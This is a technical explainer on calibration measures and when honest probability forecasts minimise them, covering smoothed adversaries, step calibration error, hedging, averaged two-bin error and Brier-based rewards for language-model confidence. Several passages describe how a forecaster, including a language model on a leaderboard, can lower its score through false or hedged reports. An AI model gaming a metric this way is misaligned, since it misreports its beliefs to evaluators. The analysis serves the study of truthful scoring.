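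For people who follow this rule, Bairaktari and colleagues construct a continuous measure that bounds swap regret. If the error per forecast is at most 0.05, someone with payoffs between 0 and 1 has a swap regret of at most 0.2 per decision. The size of the grid depends on the error but not on the decision. An advantage of this approach is that users can control how they round, but not how precise the world's probabilities are.

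People can also add noise to the forecasts before acting. According to *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025), a smooth calibration error of δ per forecast then limits their regret to order √δ per decision. This guarantee is weak when δ is small, since an error of 0.0001 allows a regret of 0.01, ignoring constants.

Users can protect themselves by rounding, but that doesn't make honesty optimal for the forecaster. The measure that Bairaktari and colleagues propose is 0 for perfectly calibrated records and positive for all others. So in the three-event blocks, a forecaster can still improve its score by making false reports that offset its bad luck.

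### Unlimited precision, not a lack of noise

The binary-search environment has almost as much outcome noise as possible. With ε = 0.001, every outcome has a variance above 0.24999, and the maximum is 0.25. More noise would barely change anything, and if the outcomes were certain, honest reports would have an error of 0.

The adversary instead must be able to choose probabilities with unlimited precision, and the forecaster must know and report them just as precisely. By event 10,000, the steps are about 10⁻³⁰¹³. A computer that stores probabilities near 1/2 as standard 64-bit numbers can't represent the steps after about the 43rd event, so the later honest forecasts would all be equal and the error would come mostly from chance.

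Few real processes have probabilities that anyone knows to four decimal places, let alone three thousand. Qiao and Zhao say that the conflict depends on this precision. A small random shift in each probability largely removes the conflict for a suitable measure, but not for U-Calibration, which also rewards forecasters for exaggerating their uncertainty.

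## The same environment with slightly perturbed probabilities

The binary-search environment depends on an adversary that can fix each probability to thousands of decimal places. Qiao and Zhao remove only this precision. Before each event, the adversary looks at all earlier outcomes and chooses a distribution over probabilities whose density never exceeds 1/c. The forecaster sees the event's actual probability p, which is drawn from this distribution, and makes its report. The event then happens with probability p. In this c-smoothed setting, the truthful report is p.

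The density limit means that p lands in any interval of width w with probability at most w/c. With c = 0.1, for example, the adversary can keep p between 0.45 and 0.55, but only by spreading it evenly over that range. As c approaches 0, the adversary regains exact control. At c = 1, it has no control, because p must be uniform between 0 and 1.

Suppose the adversary runs the binary search with targets within 0.001 of 1/2, and nature shifts each probability randomly by up to 0.005 in either direction, so c is 0.01. For a trader with a price of 0.5004, whether a forecast is above or below the price now depends mostly on the random shift and only slightly on the earlier outcomes. The trader is therefore wrong about half the time instead of every time.

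### What the perturbation stands for

The random draw can represent side information, such as a radar image that moves a forecaster's belief in rain from 50% to 47.3% or 51.8%. The assumption is that such information spreads out the forecaster's beliefs, so they don't concentrate on a single value.

This doesn't make the world noisier. The side information may nearly determine the outcome, and then most of the probabilities are close to 0 or 1, as far as the density limit allows. A radar image, for example, can leave very little outcome noise in an event that looked like a coin toss before it.

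The assumption excludes some ordinary situations. A fair coin has a probability of exactly 1/2 every time, so a sequence of fair coins isn't c-smoothed for any c. The three-event blocks aren't c-smoothed either, because they contain events that are certain. With c = 0.01, a probability can be below 0.001 at most 10% of the time, which rules out a forecaster who is almost sure of most answers. A much smaller c allows near-certainty more often but still rules out exact certainty.

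### Step calibration error

Perturbation helps only with a suitable measure. The one that Qiao and Zhao propose is the step calibration error:

step calibration error = maximum over α of | Σ over events with r ≤ α of (x − r) |.

It takes all the forecasts up to some threshold α and compares the number of events that happened with the number the forecasts implied. Its value is the largest discrepancy at any threshold. The smooth calibration error uses weights that change gradually with the forecast, whereas here the weight drops abruptly from 1 to 0 at α, much as a person's action changes at a threshold.

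In the umbrella example, it rained on all 50 days with a forecast of 49.99% and on none of the 50 days with a forecast of 50.01%. On the days with forecasts below a threshold of 50%, the forecasts implied about 25 rainy days, but it rained on 50, so the step calibration error is about 25. The smooth calibration error for the same forecasts is only about 0.005.

Qiao and Zhao prove that the measure is complete, sound and decision-theoretic. If a person's payoffs lie between −1 and 1, their regret can't exceed eight times the step calibration error.

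V-Calibration also uses thresholds, but it tests only whether a trader would have done better by always taking the same action. Step calibration error is equivalent, to within a factor of three, to the largest difference, across all prices, between the payoff a trader would expect if the forecasts were right and the payoff the trader actually gets. Payoffs above expectation count as much as payoffs below it, which will matter for forecasters who exaggerate their uncertainty.

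Even in the smoothed setting, the step calibration error on its own still rewards forecasters for offsetting bad luck with false reports. Qiao and Zhao therefore average it over random subsets of the forecasts, as Haghtalab and colleagues did with the smooth calibration error. The average is always at least half the ordinary step calibration error, so it also limits everyone's regret to at most sixteen times its value.

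### How close honesty comes to the best strategy

Qiao and Zhao's main theorem says that, in any c-smoothed setting, the subsampled step calibration error satisfies

expected error of truthful reports ≤ O(√log(1/c)) × OPT + polylog(T/c).

OPT is again the lowest expected error of any strategy, and "polylog" means a fixed power of the logarithm. The factor √ln(1/c) is about 1.5 for c = 0.1, 2.1 for c = 0.01 and 3.7 for c = 0.000001. Making the perturbation 10,000 times smaller, from 0.01 to 0.000001, raises the factor by only about 70%.

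For the binary search with 10,000 events, the expected errors are roughly as follows.

| Probabilities | Honest reports | Always 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly as the adversary chose | 1,250 | 28 |
| Shifted at random by up to 0.005 | 44 | 28 |

The shift doesn't remove the advantage of lying, but it reduces it from a factor of about 45 to a factor of about 1.6.

The theorem relies on two kinds of noise, the perturbed probabilities and the scorer's random subsets. Without the random subsets, there are c-smoothed environments in which the best strategy has an error of order √(cT) + 1, while honest reporting has an error of order √(T log(1/c)). For T = 1,000,000 events and c = 0.0001, these errors are about 11 and 3,000, ignoring constants.

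The constants in the theorem are large. Qiao and Zhao bound the honest error by (547√ln(1/c) + 1,161) times the expected square root of the total variance, plus the logarithmic terms. For events close to 50% and c = 0.01, this bound exceeds T, and is therefore uninformative, until there are about 1.8 million forecasts. The table suggests that the true constants are far smaller.

The factor √log(1/c) is a real feature of this measure, though. Qiao and Zhao show this by having the adversary run its binary search on batches of events instead of single ones. If more events in a batch occur than its probabilities implied, the adversary raises the target for the next batch. Otherwise, it lowers the target. Each move is half the size of the last, so after about log₂(1/c) moves they are too small to distinguish from the perturbation. With c = one in a million, the construction allows 16 batches.

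Usually, surpluses of events in some batches offset shortfalls in others. Here, every batch with a surplus is below the final target and every batch with a shortfall is above it, so a threshold at the final target adds up the surpluses without any shortfalls to offset them. With k batches, this increases the honest error by a factor of order √k, which is 4 for 16 batches. By contrast, unlimited precision makes the honest error proportional to T.

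### Why spreading out the probabilities helps

The proof compares honest reports with the best possible strategy. Haghtalab and colleagues had already shown that random subsets give every strategy an error of order √V or more, where V is the total variance of the outcomes (when V is at least 1). For simplicity, suppose V is proportional to T. The remaining step is to show that the error from honest reports isn't much larger than √T.

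For a single threshold chosen in advance, this is easy, because the errors of honest reports add up like a random walk. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the sum of T errors exceeds λ√T in size is at most 2exp(−2λ²). With 10,000 events, a total error above 200 in size has a probability below 0.0007.

The measure uses the worst threshold, however. For a list of N thresholds, the union bound says that the probability of a large error at any of them is at most the sum of the separate probabilities. Since these fall so quickly as λ grows, even a long list adds little. The expected size of the largest error is at most

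√(T ln(2N) / 2).

No finite list contains every possible threshold between 0 and 1. The binary search relies on this, because it settles on the damaging threshold only as the outcomes arrive. Perturbation makes a finite list sufficient. Suppose the range from 0 to 1 is divided into cells of width c/T². An event's probability lands in any given cell with a probability of at most 1/T², so few forecasts share a cell. Moving a threshold within a cell therefore changes the error by at most about one forecast, and it is enough to check the roughly T²/c cell edges. For T = 10,000 and c = 0.01, the formula gives an error of about 340, compared with an ordinary step calibration error of about 2,500 for honest reports in the unperturbed binary search.

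This argument gives a factor of √log(T/c), which still grows with T. Qiao and Zhao remove T from the factor with a technique called chaining. They start with a coarse grid of about 1/c thresholds and reach any other threshold by adding intervals of width c/2, c/4, c/8 and so on. Each level has twice as many intervals as the one before, but each interval contains at most about half as many forecasts, so its typical error shrinks by a factor of √2. The extra intervals add only a little to the logarithm, and the shrinking errors add up to a constant multiple of the largest. The total error is therefore of the same order as the coarse grid's, √(T log(1/c)).

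When c is small, the adversary can keep most events nearly certain, and V may be much smaller than T. The full proof handles this by dividing the sequence into periods according to how much variance has accumulated, as Haghtalab and colleagues did.

The perturbation matters only when the environment reacts to outcomes. If the events are independent and their probabilities are fixed in advance, honesty is optimal to within a constant factor without any perturbation, however precisely the adversary sets the probabilities. The reason is that sorting the events from least to most likely makes the error at each threshold a partial sum of a single random walk, and the largest partial sum is on average only a constant factor bigger than the last. For 10,000 events that are almost fair coins, the last sum averages about 40 and the largest about 63.

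### Hedging survives the perturbation

Forecasters can still lower their U-Calibration error by exaggerating their uncertainty, which Qiao and Zhao call hedging. Suppose 5,000 independent events each have a 20% chance and another 5,000 each have an 80% chance. An honest forecaster reports 20% and 80%, and a dishonest one reports 40% and 60%.

With honest forecasts, a trader whose price is just above 20% sells tickets on the 20% events. About half the time, more than 1,000 of those events happen and the trader regrets selling. Including the similar risk at 80%, the honest forecaster has an expected V-Calibration error of about 39. With the hedged forecasts, a trader whose price is just above 40% sells tickets on the same events, but would regret it only if more than 2,000 of them happened, which is practically impossible. The hedged forecasts have an expected error of almost exactly 0.

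The hedged forecasts are worse for some users, though. Suppose a trader can buy or sell tickets at 30 cents. With the honest forecasts, the trader makes an expected $500 by selling tickets on the unlikely events and $2,500 by buying tickets on the likely ones. With the hedged forecasts, both probabilities are above 30%, so the trader buys everything and makes an expected $2,000. This is a third less profit, but the trader has no regret because always buying was the best fixed action.

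A forecaster can even have a U-Calibration error of exactly 0 while reporting 75% for 5,000 events that are certain to happen, as long as it reports 0% for 5,000 other events that never happen. Its forecasts add up to 1,250 fewer events than occur, and its step calibration error is 1,250. The step calibration error is about 1,000 for the hedged forecasts of 40% and 60%, compared with a few dozen for honest reports.

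Perturbing the probabilities shrinks the reward for hedging but doesn't remove it. Suppose there are now a million events, half with probabilities spread evenly between 10% and 30% and half between 70% and 90%. The dishonest forecaster ignores its side information and keeps reporting 40% and 60%, and its expected error is still practically 0.

For the honest forecaster, most traders are now safer than before. A trader with a price of 30% sells tickets that are worth 20% on average, so bad luck is very unlikely to cause a loss. But a trader with a price of 10.2% sells only on about 5,000 events, with an average probability of 10.1%. About 505 of them should happen, and the trader regrets selling if more than 510 do. Chance typically moves the count by about 21, so a margin of 5 is often too small to prevent a loss. This price alone gives the honest forecaster an expected V-Calibration error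 of about 12.

Qiao and Zhao prove that in settings like this one, an honest forecaster's error is at least of order T^(1/3), while the hedging forecaster's error is exponentially small. Averaging over random subsets doesn't remove this gap. Noise in the probabilities therefore restores the incentive to be honest under subsampled step calibration but not under U-Calibration, although both measures protect decision-makers.

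### Finite precision as a substitute for noise

The union bound also suggests a way to do without the noise. The derivation below builds on Qiao and Zhao's argument but is not a theorem in their paper.

Suppose every true probability comes from a fixed list of N values. Honest reports come from the same list, so only N thresholds can give different results. The union bound then applies directly, and the expected step calibration error of honest reports is at most √(T ln(2N) / 2). The bound holds in every environment that doesn't react to the reports. The adversary may choose any value on the list after seeing all earlier outcomes, and the list may include 0, 1/2 and 1, which the smoothed setting excludes.

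If the variance is proportional to T, every strategy has a subsampled error of at least order √T, so honesty is optimal to within a factor of order √log N. If many events are nearly certain, the division into periods instead gives a bound in terms of V, plus a logarithmic term.

A computer that stores probabilities as 64-bit numbers can represent at most 2⁶⁴ values. The bound is then about 4.75√T, or 475 for 10,000 forecasts. Limiting probabilities to these values is a weak assumption if "truthful" means sincere, because a model that computes its beliefs in 64-bit arithmetic can't have beliefs outside this set. If the true probabilities need more precision, storing them as 64-bit numbers changes each by less than 10⁻¹⁶, which adds up to less than 0.0001 over a trillion forecasts.

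If forecasts are whole percentages, there are 101 possible values, and the bound falls to about 1.63√T, or 163 for 10,000 forecasts. But a forecaster with more precise beliefs has to round them, which can add an error of up to 0.005 per forecast. For example, if the adversary keeps the true probability just below 50.5%, every report of 50% is too low by nearly 0.005. The total rounding error can reach 0.005T, which exceeds √T once T is above 40,000. For a million forecasts, it can be 5,000, while √T is 1,000. When beliefs are spread evenly between the whole percentages, most of the rounding errors cancel.

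A scorer can limit both sources of error by using a finer grid for longer records. If the grid for T forecasts has a spacing of 1/√T, rounding adds at most √T/2 to the total error, and the grid has only about √T values. The spacing is one percentage point for 10,000 forecasts and a tenth of a point for a million. With a million forecasts, this limits the error from rounding to 500 and the error from chance to about 1,950.

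Qiao and Zhao use the same grid to show that a forecaster who knows nothing about the events can keep expected step calibration error to order √(T log T) against any adversary. They also give an explicit method that picks each forecast at random from at most two neighbouring values.

If the scorer rounds every report before scoring it, the score protects only people who act on the rounded forecasts. Someone who acts on the original 49.99% and 50.01% could still be wrong every day, because both round to 50%. The scheme therefore doesn't contradict Qiao and Zhao's impossibility theorem, which concerns people who act on the exact reports.

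### Adding noise to the forecasts

As the previous section mentioned, users who add noise to the forecasts before acting have regret of order √δ per decision if the smooth calibration error is δ per forecast. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated*, show where this rate comes from. In their version, each user shifts every forecast by a random amount between −σ and σ, keeps the result between 0 and 1, and acts on it. This has the same effect as rounding to a grid with spacing 2σ and a random starting point.

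The regret per decision is then at most a constant times

σ + δ/σ.

The comparison is with any fixed rule for reinterpreting the noisy forecasts, such as treating every 60% as 40%. The term σ is the loss from acting on distorted forecasts. The term δ/σ arises because noise makes a user's average behaviour change gradually as the forecast crosses a threshold, and the smooth calibration error limits the harm from gradual changes. Setting σ = √δ makes the two terms equal and gives the rate of √δ.

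The noise also hides useful information. Gopalan and colleagues compare two forecasters whose reports are all within a tiny ε of 50%. One is always on the right side of 50% and the other is always on the wrong side. Without noise, a user who guesses each outcome from the reports is always right with the first forecaster and always wrong with the second. If σ is much larger than ε, the user is right about half the time with either. The guarantee holds only because the rival rule has to use the noisy forecasts too. A rule that has access to the second forecaster's original forecasts could reverse them and always be right.

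Hartline and colleagues prove a similar result for forecasts made in sequence. If the forecasts are within ε of perfect calibration on average, adding noise gives them an ECE and a Calibration Decision Loss of order √ε per forecast. No post-processing of such forecasts can guarantee a better rate, but methods that target either error directly do better. For example, a forecaster who knows nothing can guarantee an ε of about 1/√T over T events. Adding noise then gives a total ECE of order T^(3/4), compared with the classic rate of T^(2/3). For a million events, these are about 32,000 and 10,000, ignoring constants.

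One can combine noisy users with a score that discourages lying, such as Haghtalab and colleagues' SSCE. SSCE is at least half the smooth calibration error, so a low SSCE limits these users' regret. On a million fair coins, an honest forecaster has an SSCE of about 282. The smooth calibration error is then at most 0.00056 per forecast, and the regret per decision is at most about 0.02 times a constant.

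Gokul and colleagues' measure, which combines a threshold with the Brier score, makes honesty even closer to optimal but protects these users less. With its threshold of 0.032 for a million forecasts, a low score guarantees only that the regret per decision is at most about 0.2 times a constant.

Both combinations work without any noise in the world's probabilities, but they give users weaker guarantees than step calibration does. In a c-smoothed setting with a fixed c, the honest error under step calibration is of order √T, so people who act on the exact forecasts have regret of at most order 1/√T per decision. For a million forecasts, that is 0.001 times a constant.

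## Scoring a fixed test set all at once

Developers usually evaluate a model on a test set, where the model makes all T forecasts before the scorer compares them with the answers. No forecast can react to an earlier outcome, so a forecaster can't make up for unlucky outcomes with false reports about later events. But it can still influence which forecasts the scorer pools, and under most calibration measures this is enough for lying to improve its score.

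### Hiding knowledge lowers the error

Hartline and colleagues give an example for ECE. Suppose a test set has 10,000 independent events whose true probabilities are all different and spread over the range from 1/3 to 2/3. No two honest reports are the same, so ECE compares each one with a single outcome. Each report misses its outcome by at least 1/3, and the honest forecaster's ECE is about 0.48 per forecast. A forecaster who says 50% every time gets about 0.004. A forecaster who says 55% every time is miscalibrated but still gets only about 0.05.

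Scorers usually respond by putting similar forecasts in the same bin. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that this narrows the gap but doesn't close it. If 10,000 true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the scorer uses 100 bins, honest reports get an error of about 0.031 per forecast, while a constant 50% gets about 0.003. Honest reports get the larger error because chance deviations average out over only 100 events in each bin, whereas for the constant forecast they average out over all 10,000.

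Smoother measures have the same bias. Hartline and colleagues prove that for ECE, binned ECE, the smooth calibration error and the distance from calibration, replacing every report with the average report never raises the error, whatever the outcomes are. After the replacement, the error is at most the difference between the average report and the average outcome, and under each of these measures the original error was at least that large. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities therefore never does worse by reporting only their average, and usually does better.

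The theorem of Haghtalab and colleagues on random subsets implies that lying on a test set can reduce the smooth calibration error by at most a constant factor. In a sequence, the best liar can have an error of 0 while the honest forecaster has one of order √T. Taking away the chance to react therefore removes most, but not all, of the incentive to lie.

### Averaged two-bin calibration error

Hartline and colleagues remove the rest with a measure called the averaged two-bin calibration error, or ATB. The scorer picks a threshold q between 0 and 1 and splits the forecasts into those below q and those at or above it. In each bin, it adds up the differences between report and outcome and squares the total. It then adds the two squares and divides by T². ATB is the average result over all thresholds:

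ATB = average over q of [ (Σ over events with r < q of (r − x))² + (Σ over events with r ≥ q of (r − x))² ] / T².

Dividing by T² makes this a squared error per forecast, unlike the totals in earlier sections. The step calibration error also uses thresholds, but it takes the worst one instead of averaging. The scorer can compute ATB without drawing thresholds at random, because the bins change only when q passes a report. It can sort the reports and add up at most T + 1 cases, whereas SSCE averages over 2^T subsets.

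The squares are what make ATB truthful. For 100 fair coins, the absolute misses add up to about 4 if the coins share a bin and to 50 if each has its own, so a forecaster scored on them wants few, large bins. With squares, the expected total is 25 for one bin of 100 coins and 100 × 0.25 = 25 for 100 bins of one coin, so the forecaster gains nothing by rearranging the bins. (The usual squared version of binned ECE divides each square by the size of its bin, which brings back the incentive to use large bins.)

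### Why honesty is exactly optimal

The proof takes a few lines. Fix the reports and a threshold, which together determine the bins. Let p be the true probability of each event. In any one bin,

Σ(r − x) = Σ(r − p) − Σ(x − p).

The first sum on the right is the forecaster's bias and the second is luck, which averages zero. The expected square of the left-hand side is therefore the squared bias plus the variance of the number of events that happen in the bin. For independent events, that variance is the sum of the separate variances, p(1 − p). Every event belongs to exactly one bin, so adding the bins together always gives the same total, V, however the reports arranged them. Averaging over thresholds then gives

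expected ATB = (ATB with p in place of x) + V/T².

The reports have no effect on the second term. The first term can't be negative, and it is zero when every report equals p, so no other set of reports has a lower expected error than the honest one.

This argument doesn't require the events to be noisy. The probabilities can include 0, 1/2 and 1, and an adversary can choose them to any number of decimal places. Truthfulness doesn't require the threshold to be random either. Any way of sorting events into bins works, as long as it doesn't use the outcomes.

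Soundness requires more than one bin. A measure that put every forecast in one bin would be truthful, but it would check only the average forecast. It would give an error of 0 to a forecaster who says 0% for 500 events that all happen and 100% for 500 that don't. ATB gives this forecaster 0.5, because every threshold separates the two groups. Hartline and colleagues prove that two bins are enough in general, since ATB is never less than 2/9 of the square of the smooth calibration error per forecast.

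ATB is also complete, because V/T² is at most 1/(4T). On a million fair coins, an honest forecaster has an expected ATB of 0.00000025, while one who says 53% every time has about 0.0009, or 3,600 times as much. The same mistake raises the score by only 0.36% under the measure that Gokul and colleagues designed for sequences.

ATB wouldn't be truthful if outcomes arrived in sequence, where no complete and sound measure can be exactly truthful. If 100 coin flips are followed by enough certain events, a forecaster can offset its bad luck on the coins and get an ATB of 0, compared with 25/T² for honest reports. The proof of truthfulness fails here because the forecaster chooses the bins after seeing some of the outcomes.

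### Ties, and what a low score means

Honesty is never worse than another policy, but it can tie. Suppose a test set has two events with true probabilities of 25% and 75%. Honest reports have an expected ATB of 0.09375, and so do two reports of 50%, whose biases cancel. (Under the smooth calibration error, honesty loses outright, with 0.234 per forecast against 0.188.)

The tie depends on knowing that the test set is balanced. If each event is equally likely to have a probability of 25% or 75%, and the forecaster must choose its policy before it knows which events the test set contains, honesty still scores 0.09375, but always saying 50% scores a worse 0.125. Hartline and colleagues prove that honesty is then the only optimal policy. These conditions apply to a model that answers each question without seeing the others.

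The honest forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.1875 per forecast and the other's is 0.25. Dividing each by two, the number of forecasts, gives their ATBs. The same calculation, with the relevant number of forecasts, works for every calibrated forecaster on a randomly drawn test set. ATB therefore ranks calibrated forecasters in the same order as the Brier score, but the differences between them shrink as the test set grows. A penalty for miscalibration doesn't shrink, so on a large test set it outweighs those differences.

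A low ATB doesn't protect everyone who acts on the forecasts. The umbrella forecasts of 49.99% and 50.01% misled their user every day, but only one threshold in 5,000 lies between them, so their ATB is about 0.000025. That is a hundredth of the ATB that an honest forecaster of 100 fair coins expects.

### Two coins that always match

The derivation used independence once, to replace the variance of a sum with the sum of the variances. The following calculation, which is not in the paper by Hartline and colleagues, drops the independence assumption.

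Suppose two coins are each fair but always land the same way. The honest report for each is 50%, so both reports fall in the same bin at every threshold. The forecasts imply 1 head, but the actual number is either 0 or 2. The squared difference is always 1, so the ATB is 1/4.

Now suppose the forecaster reports 0.5 − d for one coin and 0.5 + d for the other. A share 2d of the thresholds falls between the two reports and separates them. The squares then add up to (0.5 − d)² + (0.5 + d)² = 0.5 + 2d², whichever way the coins land. At the other thresholds the total is still 1. The expected ATB is

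[ 2d(0.5 + 2d²) + (1 − 2d) ] / 4 = (1 − d + 4d³)/4.

This is lowest, at about 0.20, when d = 0.29. The forecaster does best by reporting 21% and 79% for two coins it knows to be fair, which lowers its expected error by about a fifth. Giving the coins different probabilities helps because two matching misses increase the error more when the scorer adds them before squaring.

A large lie still helps when the correlation is weaker, but it helps less. If the correlation between the coins is 0.1, the best reports of this kind are 41% and 59%, and they lower the expected ATB by about 1%. With 1,000 coins and the same correlation between every pair, reporting 41% for half of them and 59% for the rest lowers it by about 6%. The measure also stops being complete in this case, because the honest forecaster's expected ATB stays above 0.025 however many coins there are.

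Mutually exclusive events create the opposite incentive. Suppose exactly one of two candidates will win, with probabilities of 40% and 60%. Honest reports have an expected ATB of 0.024, while reporting 50% for both always gives an ATB of 0.

The Brier score avoids this problem because it scores each forecast separately. Reporting 21% and 79% for the matching coins would add 0.083 per forecast.

### One uncertain fact behind many answers

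A forecaster's beliefs about test items can be correlated even when the items are independent in the world. Suppose a forecaster will see two tosses of a coin and thinks the coin lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time, with equal probability. It gives each toss a 50% chance of heads. But it gives two heads a 34% chance, because (0.2² + 0.8²)/2 = 0.34, whereas two independent tosses of a fair coin would have a 25% chance. The tosses are independent given the coin's bias, but because the forecaster doesn't know the bias, its beliefs about them have a correlation of 0.36.

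Machine-learning researchers make the same distinction for neural networks. *From Predictions to Decisions* (2021) separates a prediction about one item from a joint prediction about several, and represents a model's uncertainty about how labels arise by treating the environment as random. An ordinary network gives probabilities only for single items. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) explains that multiplying these probabilities together is right for uncertainty that no amount of data could resolve, but misses the dependence between labels that comes from uncertainty that more data would resolve.

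This kind of dependence can create a large penalty for honesty. In an example adapted from a puzzle that Hartline and colleagues discuss, a doctor uses a scanner that has flagged 500 of 1,000 tumours. The doctor thinks the scanner is equally likely to be working perfectly or broken. If it works, all the flagged tumours are malignant and none of the others are. If it is broken, half of each group is malignant. The honest forecasts are therefore a 75% chance of malignancy for each flagged tumour and 25% for each of the others.

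These forecasts will look miscalibrated whether or not the scanner works. If it works, all of the tumours given 75% are malignant, and if it is broken, about half are. Saying 50% for every tumour will look calibrated in both cases. The honest forecasts have an expected ATB of about 0.016, and the uninformative ones have about 0.0001. A larger test set doesn't help, and neither does a different calibration measure, because any measure that gives calibrated records a low error and miscalibrated ones a high error will give the uninformative forecasts the better score here. The Brier score correctly ranks the honest forecasts higher, with 0.1875 per forecast against 0.25 (lower is better).

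The guarantee for ATB is exact if "truthful" means reporting the true probabilities of independent events. If it means reporting sincere beliefs, the guarantee covers only forecasters who regard the items as independent, which few forecasters who are unsure of shared facts will do.

If the forecasts were made in sequence, the doctor would learn after a few patients whether the scanner worked and adjust the later forecasts. Honest reports that use all earlier outcomes have uncorrelated errors even when the events depend on each other, which is why the theorem of Haghtalab and colleagues allows dependent events. With a fixed test set, a forecaster can't use later reports to offset earlier bad luck, and can't learn from earlier outcomes either.

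Real test sets contain many related questions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecaster in 2023 that gives each side even odds in the next US presidential election and has to answer many questions about US politics in 2025. It could pick a winner and make every other forecast as if that result were certain. This would give it a much better chance of topping a leaderboard than calibrated forecasts would. The incentive comes from rewarding only first place. If every answer depended entirely on the election, the gamble would have an expected Brier score of 0.5 per question, twice the 0.25 expected from honest forecasts, but also an even chance of a perfect score.

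It is less clear that language models hold joint beliefs consistent enough for them to exploit. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked models for the probabilities of related events based on stock returns. They then calculated how much a trader could be sure of winning by betting against the answers, which would be zero if the probabilities were consistent. They found substantial inconsistency, which grew when the events had richer logical connections and could increase tenfold when the question included irrelevant details. A model like this probably couldn't work out the best distortion for a given test set. But a cruder policy, such as answering 50% whenever a source might be unreliable, doesn't require that calculation, and developers who select models by a calibration measure could favour it unintentionally.

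Scorers can reduce the problem by keeping only one question about each underlying fact. That won't remove broader doubts that affect every answer, such as whether the model's knowledge of a whole subject is reliable.

### More than two possible answers

Lu and colleagues give two extensions of the squared-error method to classifiers that choose among more than two labels. The simpler one, the classwise error, treats each label as a separate yes-or-no question ("is this a cat?"), computes a squared binned error for each, and averages over the labels. The same decomposition applies to each label, so honesty is exactly optimal when the items are independent.

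In practice, scorers more often check only the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gives to its top label. Applying a truthful yes-or-no measure to this number doesn't work, because the model also chooses which label is on top. Suppose there are ten labels and every image has a 50% chance of being a cat, a 40% chance of being a dog and a 10% chance of being a fox. An honest model says "cat" with 50% confidence. On n images, its expected squared error is 0.25/n, all of it due to chance. A dishonest model gives all ten labels 10%, and the tie-breaking rule happens to select "fox". It is right 10% of the time, as its confidence implies, but its expected error is only 0.09/n, because the results vary less when the answer is wrong 90% of the time than when it is wrong half the time.

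Lu and colleagues correct this by adding the share of wrong answers, divided by n. If the top label has a true probability q and the model reports it correctly, each image contributes q(1 − q) + (1 − q) = 1 − q² to the expected error, before dividing by n². This amount falls as q rises, so the model does best by choosing the most likely label. In the example, the honest model's expected error is 0.75/n and the dishonest one's is 0.99/n. The added term is at most 1/n, so it approaches zero as the test set grows and the measure remains complete and sound.

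### Rankings that depend on the number of bins

Lu and colleagues also tested whether truthful errors rank real models more consistently. They used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with 5,000 images for testing. They trained one small classifier, MobileNetV3-Small, 40 times on different amounts of data and saved versions throughout each run. They also trained nine classifiers of different designs five times each. Before scoring each version, they applied temperature scaling, which makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme by a single factor chosen on separate images.

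They then ranked the versions by calibration error, once with 2,000 bins and once with 5. The table gives the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse order.

| Calibration error | One design, 40 runs | Nine designs, 45 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Usual confidence error | −0.285 | 0.624 |
| Corrected confidence error | 0.272 | 0.760 |
| Classwise error | 0.895 | 0.907 |

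Within the single design, the usual error tends to reverse the ranking when the number of bins changes. With 2,000 bins, more accurate versions almost always look better calibrated (the correlation between calibration error and the share of wrong answers is 0.972), but with 5 bins they tend to look worse (−0.277). The truthful errors don't reverse the ranking, though the corrected confidence error preserves it only weakly. Across the nine designs, the usual error doesn't reverse the ranking either.

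Lu and colleagues conclude that the flip is an artefact of an untruthful measure. The evidence for this is mixed, because the truthful error measures partly reflect accuracy. The correction to the confidence error is proportional to the share of wrong answers, and for calibrated models the classwise error is proportional to the Brier score.

A rough calculation shows how much the number of bins matters. Suppose a model is right on 80% of the 5,000 images. If it is calibrated, its corrected confidence error is about (1 − 0.8²)/5,000 = 0.000072. If it is overconfident by two percentage points throughout, m equal bins add 0.02²/m. With 5 bins this adds 0.00008, roughly doubling the error, but with 2,000 bins it adds a negligible 0.0000002. The ranking at 2,000 bins is therefore almost entirely by accuracy, and the measured correlation with the share of wrong answers is 0.998. The usual error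 with 5 bins may be the better guide to miscalibration, since luck mostly cancels out in large bins. The more accurate versions may really have been slightly worse calibrated.

Truthful errors are guaranteed to rank models consistently only when the models are already close to calibrated. Lu and colleagues warn that language models often aren't, because instruction tuning and reinforcement learning can leave their stated probabilities far from how often they are right.

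## Training a language model to state its confidence

If a language model's stated confidence is unreliable, its developer can make confidence part of its training. The model answers a question, states the probability that its answer is right, and gets a reward that depends on both the answer and the stated probability. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many responses to each question and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

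Most training of this kind gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Guessing then costs nothing, and the stated confidence has no effect on the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted the Brier score of the stated confidence c, which gives

right answer: 1 − (1 − c)²

wrong answer: −c².

Under this reward, a right answer given with 90% confidence earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. Each answer is scored separately, so a model can't use one answer to offset bad luck on another, as forecasters can under calibration measures. The new difficulty is that the model also writes the answer, so it chooses the event on which its confidence is scored.

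### Fixed answers and uncertain models

Once a model has written its answer, the outcome is no longer noisy. The only uncertainty left is the model's own, as Damani and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote to their main theorem.

Training turns this uncertainty into a number by averaging over questions. Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right but can't tell which ones, so it states the same confidence, c, for all of them. As c increases, the reward changes at a rate of 2(1 − c) for each right answer and −2c for each wrong one. These effects cancel when 600(1 − c) = 400c, so the best confidence is 60%.

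A model gets a higher average reward if it can tell which questions it is more likely to answer correctly. When it honestly reports its chance p of being right, its average reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², so saying 60% every time gives 0.36 per question. If the model can distinguish 500 questions on which it is right 90% of the time from 500 on which it is right 30% of the time, it still gets 600 right, but reporting 90% and 30% raises its average reward to 0.45.

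Some ignorance is hard to avoid. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the example of birthdays, which a model can't work out from patterns if it hasn't learned them. They show that, in a simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model trained only to predict text should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

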